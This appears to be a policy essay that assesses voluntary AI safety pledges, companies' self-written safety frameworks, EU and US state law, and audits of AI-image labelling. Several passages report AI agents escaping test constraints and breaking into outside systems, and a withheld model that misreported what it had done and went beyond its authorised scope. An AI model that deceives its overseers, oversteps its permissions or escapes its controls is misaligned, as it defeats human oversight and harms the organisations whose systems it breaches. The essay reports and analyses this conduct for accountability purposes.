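The Munich pledge also had a timing problem that the White House pledge did not. A pledge about a particular event needs to be checked before the event, but this one concerned the 2024 elections and the Center's review came out in 2025. If a signatory had done nothing, voters would have learned of it only after they had voted.

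### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The 2026 pledge followed several incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints. In July they breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, and announced on the 28th that it was cancelling the release of a new model that had failed its safety standards. The next day Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House.

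Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Five of the six companies had also signed the 2023 pledges. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not this time, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

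Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) during training and use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
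2. An internal team, which makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator", which assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

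Listed companies oversee their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board audit committee. This arrangement is worth borrowing. But a financial auditor applies published rules that the client did not write and issues an opinion that any investor can read, and the law punishes companies that falsify their figures.

The Accord has no equivalent of these. It contains no penalty and no requirement to publish the auditor's findings. It also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which will give them a large say in the criteria that their own auditors apply.

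The Accord's four layers omit several promises from 2023: to protect model weights, to reward outsiders who find flaws, to mark AI-generated images and to report publicly on what models can do. The signatories had given the least evidence of keeping the promise on model weights. The Accord describes in more detail how a company should supervise its models, but it covers fewer subjects than the 2023 pledge.

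### What the companies must do by January

The companies set no dates in September. On 3 December they met members of the government's AI task force and agreed on some dates, which the White House announced in a statement reported by CNA (2026). The promises are worded with different verbs.

| Subject of the promise | Verb in the statement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A team of the company's own to watch over model safety | "form" | 31 December 2026 |
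| An outside auditor for the same purpose | "hire" | 31 December 2026 |
| A process for introducing internal controls | "announce" | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for those controls | "having in place" | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors to review compliance | "aim to have" | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges set no date for starting or finishing an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed this out on 6 December, before any of the deadlines had passed, and noted that the pledges remain voluntary. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, fulfil its pledge, and not receive a report for years. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires audits every year.

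The deadlines are also awkwardly ordered. The auditor should be hired by the end of December, and the board committee should review compliance by the end of January, when the minimum standards are also due. An auditor hired at the end of December is unlikely to have examined a frontier developer's controls by then, especially if the minimum standards for those controls are still being written. So the first reviews will probably rest on what the companies' own staff tell the board.

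The auditor's job has also changed slightly. In September the auditor was to assess whether the company's controls "are operating as intended". Under the December statement, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety", a phrase that also covers the internal team. The change may just be loose drafting, but if it is deliberate, it matters, because an auditor who helps to run the monitoring would later have to judge its own work.

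### A first step, or a substitute for law

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" and said it should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. There is a reasonable case for this view. Fierce competitors agreed on the same four layers, so if they all comply, none has to fear that a rival is saving money by doing without an auditor. The Accord also calls for an independent assessment of a company's controls. The 2023 pledge called for outsiders to help red-team models, but not for such an assessment. Anyone who, like Karnofsky, sees early commitments as prototypes can cite this as an improvement.

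The signatories also left room for legislation, agreeing that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The White House is weighing whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the companies will already have the teams, auditors and committees that the law would require, and lawmakers will know which parts of the framework work.

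Critics expect the Accord to take the place of such a law. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Before the signing, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had warned that the meeting would be "an utter failure" unless it produced "real guardrails".

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The first draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies had pushed for 14. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic praised the order. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called it a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough". He said the government must be able to block the release of dangerous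 systems.

Events in the Senate on the day of the Accord seem at first to support the critics. Mark Warner, the senator who had questioned the Munich signatories in 2024, asked the chamber to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Meanwhile, House Speaker Mike Johnson stood with Trump and the executives at the White House. Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

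But the timing is weak evidence of cause, and the bill might well have failed that day even without the lunch. On the morning of the 29th, before anyone had signed, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between the parties had already stalled and that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Johnson had told an interviewer the day before that heavy regulation would lose the race with China. And because one senator can block unanimous consent, the objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

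The evidence of displacement would be stronger if lawmakers who had supported mandatory audits withdrew that support and cited the Accord as their reason. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give some reason to watch for this. A bill that turned the four layers into legal duties would be evidence against displacement.

### How the two pledges answer the five questions

Some of the 2026 companies' promises are specific enough to check with little interpretation. For example, it will be clear on 1 January 2027 whether each company has hired an auditor. The 2023 pledge contained almost nothing this definite, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could score anyone. But the more important parts of the Accord are no clearer than the old commitments. Each company decides for itself what counts as "robust" controls and, for now, where to set its "minimum" standards.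 Companies also promise only to aim to convene a board committee by 31 January, so one that misses the date can still claim to have kept its promise.

The 2023 pledge called for outside red-teaming, but apart from public reporting it gave outsiders no way to verify what a company had done. OpenAI and Anthropic later went further than the other fourteen signatories had, signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. The Accord puts an auditor inside each company, which is a real advance, but it does not specify what the auditor may examine. OpenAI set its own terms for the four assessors it named in November, and the other signatories are free to set narrower ones.

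The company also chooses and pays the person who checks it, whereas the 2023 pledges included no auditor. The Accord requires the auditor to be "independent" but doesn't define the word, although whether an audit deserves trust depends heavily on that definition. Nothing in the Accord would stop a company from replacing a critical auditor with a more accommodating one, as X was free to do under the Digital Services Act. The September text also allows an "auditor or evaluator", so an evaluator who runs tests on a model and reports the scores might satisfy it without judging whether the company's controls meet a standard. The December statement mentions only an auditor, which would close this gap if the companies take it literally.

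The newer pledge is weaker on publication. One of the eight commitments of 2023 was to report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests, and those reports could help answer seven of the 30 questions. Under the Accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board. Researchers repeating Wang and colleagues' exercise in 2028 could count the companies that had announced an auditor, but might have no way to learn what any auditor had concluded.

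Neither pledge sets a penalty for failure. Apple disclosed evidence for four of the 30 items it had signed up to, and the pledge provided no sanction for the rest. The Accord at least makes someone responsible for fixing problems, but gives the job to a committee of the company's own directors. Any stronger enforcement would have to come from outside the Accord. A company that falsely announced on 31 December that it had hired an auditor would be making the same kind of plainly false claim for which the FTC pursued TRUSTe, but a company that hired one and ignored its findings would not.

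## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. In most frameworks, the company sets a threshold, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the framework prescribes a consequence, such as tighter security, a delay or a decision not to release the model.

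A few developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each have one. Under the Seoul pledge, each company would write its own rules, in more detail than the short list that was the same for every company in the White House pledges. Outsiders could then hold each company to its rules.

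### What the companies promised in Seoul

The sixteen companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, committed them to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and explaining how they had chosen them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, a stronger commitment than any other AI pledge of the period contained.

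The text also came close to requiring auditability. Under its closing definitions, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the companies kept control of almost everything else. They set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". They also chose the tests and only had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part.

The pledge also lets companies change their approach, which "may evolve" as long as they announce the change and give their reasons. This permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy. Read literally, it would let a signatory withdraw its strongest promise without breaking the pledge.

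### Who published, and what they published

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris, on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter AI safety, announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and gave Anthropic the best grade, a B-.

Of the ten, Meta had published a framework that the Midas Project judged incomplete, and xAI had published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a full version in August 2025, six months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled while xAI's document was still a draft, also records that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. Seven signatories, including Mistral and Nvidia, had published nothing.

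By late 2025, twelve of the pledge's twenty signatories had safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not fulfilled the pledge. It set no penalty for failing to do so.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The six researchers work at SaferAI, a group that also lobbies for firm enforcement of AI law. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Vague wording was a common weakness. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", and often did not say who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal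 audit.

As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a young industry's poor score against nuclear power is not very surprising. They also graded documents rather than conduct. A more informative figure is the 54% that a hypothetical company would score by copying the best answer to each question from its competitors. Some AI company had already put each of those practices in writing, so the immaturity of the science alone cannot explain the gap between 18% and 54%.

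### When a model reaches a threshold

xAI's August 2025 framework contained a rule clear enough for anyone to apply. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty, xAI would not deploy it. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports for the Midas Project. xAI explained that the model was meant for coding, so the threshold didn't apply. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it writes and runs code on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%.

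In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. By Gallagher's reading, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. The company said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for such autonomy. Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher, thought the wording was perfectly clear.

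The same month, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. It then said that it had done additional tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

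The Midas Project looks for breaches, so some of its readings of the companies' rules may be wrong. But xAI and OpenAI disputed the meaning of their own rules, not the results that critics cited against them, and each company was the only judge of what its rules meant. Google's case depended on which model customers were using, a fact that no outsider could check.

### Changing the rules

A company can avoid breaching its framework by rewriting it first. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 described a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0, published later in 2025, changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the revision removed both the example of a 2x speedup and the fixed baseline years, which outsiders could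 have used to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and found that OpenAI had weakened its promise of outside access for testing. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. The second has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes omits this one. OpenAI did announce that it had loosened another rule, so that it can adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them.

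Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had, in effect, committed the company to put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave as a second reason that the threat of a pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

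Karnofsky's second reason deserves more attention than the first. If crossing a threshold has a ruinous consequence for a company, the company has a motive to find that no model has crossed it, and under a self-written framework it also runs the test. Anthropic concluded that it should remove the consequence. Having an outside party run the test would also have relieved the pressure, but Anthropic would still have been at a disadvantage to competitors who had promised less.

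Anthropic explained the end of the pause at length, as the Seoul pledge requires. But its account omitted 27 of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted in version 3.0 and described another 31 only in general terms. One omitted change removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a copy marked up to show every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

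Taking seven companies together, Zhu traced twelve revisions. Eight of them came with some explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

| How the company's own account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified it and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the general subject only | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to give reasons publicly.

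Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. However, the 75% figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If those count as improvements, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. The results also vary by company and year. Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, for example, strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

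Zhu's study has one author and no second human coder. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. When two other Claude models re-coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial, so the finding that companies never mentioned 30% of changes is more reliable than the finding that they did not fully identify 64%.

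Anthropic comes closest to treating its safety policy as a prototype, as Karnofsky recommended. Its policy has had nine versions, while those of OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have had two each. Users of a prototype can usually tell what changed in a new release, but a company can weaken its safety policy without announcing the change. An auditor who checks the company against only the current text will then accept the weaker version as the standard.

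### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done and, without checking first, went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessor in other ways, such as giving up less easily on hard tasks.

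OpenAI gave up a flagship product on the eve of its annual developer conference, the same day Anthropic launched a competing model. Nobody outside OpenAI had ordered it to. This is the best evidence that a company's own standard can bind it, even when the standard conflicts with a launch date.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence that published frameworks work. Jain spoke of a "bar", and the news reports mention the company's standards for safety and alignment, but none of them identifies a clause that GPT-6.1 had failed in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's public document. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, a Senate hearing on rogue AI was due that week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI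 Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports. It is impossible to say whether the same test results would have stopped the release without that pressure.

The public framework had a clearer effect on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, delaying and restricting its release but not preventing it. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", a danger level in the framework, for cybersecurity. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it confirmed the rating, which means that a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It then released the model in stages and reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small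 group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during testing, insisted that same August that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models. But when each company writes its own standard, the public has no common measure for comparing the two decisions.

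### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must maintain a safety framework that meets certain criteria and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must review the framework at least once a year, record how and why it changed, and send each update to the Office within five business days.

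Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. Mistral signed despite having missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework.

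Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. A company that breaches these duties can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These give it evidence that does not depend on what a company chooses to publish.

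The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. It asked leading developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It also sent requests to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out that these requests are legally binding and that companies risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers. The companies that ignored the Brennan Center's questions about the Munich elections accord did not risk a fine.

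In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, and it received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. It has not fined anyone under these powers.

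The companies have at least one possible defence, because the break-ins happened during testing and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The outcome matters for safety frameworks because some of the worst risks they describe, such as losing control of a model, can arise before its release.

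### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

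A company can therefore be fined for breaking its own framework, whereas signatories of the Seoul pledge faced no such penalty. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would have been about $600 million on that revenue.

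A law that requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to less in those frameworks. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework, which the state can enforce, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

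Any company's lawyers would probably have advised something similar. In the compliance framework, Anthropic also promises to list the changes with each update, which SB 53 does not require. Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits from the voluntary policy to a compliance document. Zhu counted this as a weakening, but it may have made those commitments easier to enforce. However, Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so nobody can check the list of changes against them.

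The duty to justify changes has not yet made revisions easier to follow. In the three revisions with an explanation that Zhu traced from before 2026, companies did not fully identify 60% of material changes. In the five from 2026, they did not fully identify 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. But a justification can be honest and still leave out most of what changed, so Zhu proposes that the law also require a list of every altered commitment and the direction of each change.

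New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them. According to The Paypers, the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
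|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities can enforce | Reducing severe risks, documenting tests, reporting serious incidents | Publishing a framework, following it, justifying changes, reporting incidents | Publishing a framework, following it, reporting incidents |
| What the company decides | Its thresholds and tests, subject to the code's criteria if it has signed | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards |
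| Who checks the models | The company, though the AI Office can run its own tests | The company | The company |

The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best. This is a good reason to keep detailed thresholds out of a statute, but a less convincing reason to let each company set its own, since a regulator or an independent body could write standards and update them as often as the companies do.

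Illinois has addressed the last row of the table by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. However, an auditor can only check whether a company follows the rules that exist. Gallagher suggests that an auditor asked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably answer yes, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

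## Content Credentials and the labelling of AI images

Developers such as OpenAI and Google have promised to mark the images and videos their tools make, as the White House signatories did in 2023, and social media companies have promised to label those files when users post them. Anyone can check these promises without the companies' help by making an AI image, posting it and seeing whether a label appears. When journalists did this 516 times in 2025, the platforms labelled about a third of the posts.

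### From the image generator to the label

The main technical standard for marking files is Content Credentials, which comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential is a record of a file's origin that travels inside the file. C2PA's *FAQs* explains the cryptography. For an AI image, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes a record that names the tool and identifies the image as AI-made.
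2. It computes a hash of the image and the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data behind it.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from an approved authority lets others confirm which product signed.
4. When somebody uploads the image, the platform looks for the record, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.
5. If everything matches, the platform shows users a label and, ideally, lets them read the record.

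Faking a credential would mean breaking modern cryptography, but removing one is easy. A checker will notice if someone edits the picture, because the hash in the record no longer matches it, but has nothing to check if the whole record is gone. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere was enough to strip the metadata. Cropping also defeated the labels. C2PA's remedy is to hide a watermark in the picture, or to keep a digital fingerprint of it, so that a checker can find a stored copy of the lost record.

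The platform can also keep the record from reaching users. It may never check for the record, or check only for a different kind of tag. It may read the record without showing users anything, or delete it during the upload.

A missing label therefore does not prove that an image is a photograph. The image may come from a generator that attaches no credential, which is the kind a careful forger would choose. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". One danger is that people used to seeing labels will start to trust fakes that lack them.

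### What C2PA members agree to

Six companies set up the coalition in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). By November 2026, C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering members, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. It also listed 37 general members and several hundred contributors, among them the New York Times, Bank of America and Pyrmont Brewery. According to an introductory slide deck from C2PA (2025), companies join the steering committee by invitation and become general members by application, while the contributor level is open.

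New members sign an agreement and a charter drawn up with the Joint Development Foundation, the legal body that hosts the coalition. These let C2PA use a member's logo to identify it as a member. Members who join the technical working group also agree to license any patents needed to use the standard. This obligation is enforceable, and it is useful because it lets anyone build Content Credentials into a product without paying a licence fee or joining the coalition.

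The charter does not require members to use the standard. A member that makes an image generator need not attach credentials, and one that runs a social network need not read them or show labels. An earlier version stated that no member had to announce or market products based on the coalition's work. The October 2025 version, Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), omits that sentence but adds no duty to use the standard. The new charter lets the steering committee adopt policies that bind every member. If the committee cannot reach consensus, 75% of its active members can decide. So the coalition could require its members to label AI content, but the companies that would have to do the most labelling work would be voting on the policy.

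Standards bodies exist to write specifications, and many would lose members if they also enforced compliance. This becomes a problem when the public takes a company's place on the list as evidence that the company labels AI content.

C2PA does check some products through its conformance programme, which lets companies that make software for writing or reading credentials apply for a place on a public list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants sign a legal agreement, supply diagrams and documentation, and answer questions from the programme's staff. Trust Over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary of a talk on the programme, reports that applicants at first only had to declare that they met the requirements, with independent checks to follow later. It explains that the organisers wanted to launch quickly and that auditing was complicated.

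This programme tests whether software reads a credential correctly. Even a rigorous version would not test whether platforms show users a label, which matters most to users, so a platform could pass without showing one.

### Posting fakes and looking for labels

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file had a credential containing the words "Issued by OpenAI". It then posted the clip to eight platforms using their default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers see only if they click through. All eight platforms stripped the credential, so nobody who came across the clip there could inspect its origin.

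The test used only one video, but all eight platforms failed to keep its credential, which is hard to attribute to chance. Not every platform had broken a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised to label only images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with the standard. Andrew Jenks, the coalition's executive chair, did not contest the results. He replied that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry "must continue evolving" its methods.

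Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own in-app tool.

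Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people driving C2PA, admitted that "display on platforms is inconsistent". Parsons said many platforms read the credentials but sometimes used them only internally, and expected more platforms to show labels in the coming months.

That prediction partly came true. In March 2026 Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether a post was labelled also depended on the device used to upload it.

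An analysis by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, shows that LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but failed on different companies' content. IPTC has its own metadata tag for AI content, which is an alternative to a C2PA record.

| Platform | Google's content (complex C2PA record) | OpenAI's content (simpler C2PA record) | Meta's content (IPTC tag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | labelled | labelled | not labelled |
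| Pinterest | not labelled | labelled | labelled |
| Instagram | C2PA apparently not read | C2PA apparently not read | some labelled |

A platform that combined LinkedIn's method with Pinterest's could have recognised content from all three companies, so it is hard to blame the failures on missing technology. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". IPTC has an interest in seeing its tag used more widely, but the results support Quinn. IPTC suggests that every generator write both kinds of mark, which would take little effort.

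Meta's record is the oddest. The company helps govern the C2PA standard as a member of its steering committee, yet in March its generator did not seem to be attaching C2PA records and Instagram did not seem to be reading them. Meta did write IPTC tags to mark images.

### How much improved between the two audits

Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of test files in March than in October, and Google attached C2PA records more consistently. The two audits used different sets of files, so an easier mix in March may account for part of the rise, but it cannot account for all of it. TikTok labelled nothing made with outside tools in October, but it labelled about a third of Indicator's March files, all of which were made with outside tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest had put no warning on the Post's Sora video, but five months later they labelled every image and video from OpenAI's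 models.

Nobody outside the companies can say why they improved. They may have been responding to bad publicity or preparing for laws due that August. Some of the work was probably under way already, as Parsons had suggested. Instagram had the same publicity and faced the same laws but did not improve.

### Why outsiders could run these tests

The testers made the files themselves, so nobody could dispute that the content was AI-generated. A label is also either present or absent, and a platform cannot hide it from testers without hiding it from everyone else. Outsiders cannot check a promise to protect model weights this way, because the evidence is on the company's own servers. The same is true of most safety frameworks, because the developer runs the tests and interprets the threshold.

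C2PA deserves some of the credit, because its free public tool for reading credentials lets people without special access test AI companies' claims. OpenAI had stated that all Sora videos had a credential. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how one Sora user ran downloaded videos through the tool and found none. The Washington Post did find a credential in its own clip, so the result may depend on the type of account or download.

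Posting tests are less useful for finding out why a label is missing. Instagram could have ignored a credential, or read it and chosen not to show a label, and an outsider would see the same unlabelled picture. The tests also used content from three large companies that mark their output, so they don't measure how many fakes platforms catch when the maker is trying to hide that AI was used.

Indicator's results are still more informative than the companies' own figures because they include a labelling rate, even though Indicator's sample was tiny by comparison. When TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. Without knowing how much AI content people had posted, readers could not tell whether TikTok had labelled most of it or a small fraction.

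Some of the pressure for outside testing has come from C2PA's own members. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a contributor member, responded to the October audit by calling for "rigorous verification". The human rights group WITNESS, a general member, helped Indicator test AI companies' detection tools in 2026. Joining C2PA has not kept critics quiet, but they could not make Instagram respond to a bad result.

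### What California and the EU now require

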